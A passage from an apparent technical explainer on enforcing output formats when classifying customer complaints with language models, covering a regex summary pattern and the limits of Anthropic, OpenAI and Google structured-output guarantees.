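^[^.!?#\n]{20,200}\. [^.!?#\n]{20,200}\. ### (Billing|Delivery|Product|Service)$
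```

It requires two stretches of 20 to 200 characters, each ending in a full stop, then the separator and a category. The summary can't contain a hash mark, so the separator can appear only once.

But the pattern also bans full stops within a sentence, so the model can't write "£49.50" and has to leave out the pence or reword the sentence. If a sentence reaches 200 characters, the model has to end it there, even if it is incomplete. OpenAI warns that a model can respond to a grammar with very long or repetitive text that is valid but wrong, and suggests a tighter grammar, worked examples or more reasoning effort. The company should therefore test an enforced format on the same 200 complaints before using it.

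### What structured-output features guarantee

The developers' JSON features prevent most parse failures, but users still need to do some checks with each one. The developers' documentation from the second half of 2026 describes the following limits.

Anthropic guarantees valid JSON with the required fields and the right data types, except when the model refuses or the output is cut off at the token limit. It doesn't guarantee that a value from a permitted list will keep its capitalization. "Late delivery" could come back as "Late Delivery" with no error, so a program should ignore case when it compares categories. The guarantee also doesn't cover limits on text length or the size of numbers. Anthropic's software library can move these limits into the field descriptions and check the output afterwards. The model could still write an overlong video title, but the check would then raise an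 error.

OpenAI supports text patterns and numeric limits in its schemas, but warns that the model always tries to fill in the schema and may invent values when the input doesn't fit. If a customer writes only to say thank you, a schema with four categories forces the model to pick one. A fifth category, "None", could cover such messages, with an explanation in the prompt of when to use it. OpenAI also says structured outputs can contain mistakes, and suggests clearer instructions, examples or smaller tasks.

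Google promises syntactically correct JSON but tells developers to always validate the values and to plan for outputs that match the schema but are wrong. It supports only part of the JSON Schema standard and may reject very large or deeply nested schemas.

If the company moves the complaint output to JSON, it still has to check a sample of the content. It also has to count the sentences in the summary, unless it enforces the number with a pattern like the one above.

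Any complaint that fails every step should go to a member of staff. Assigning it to a default category such as Service would keep the software running, but it would hide the failure and inflate that category's count.
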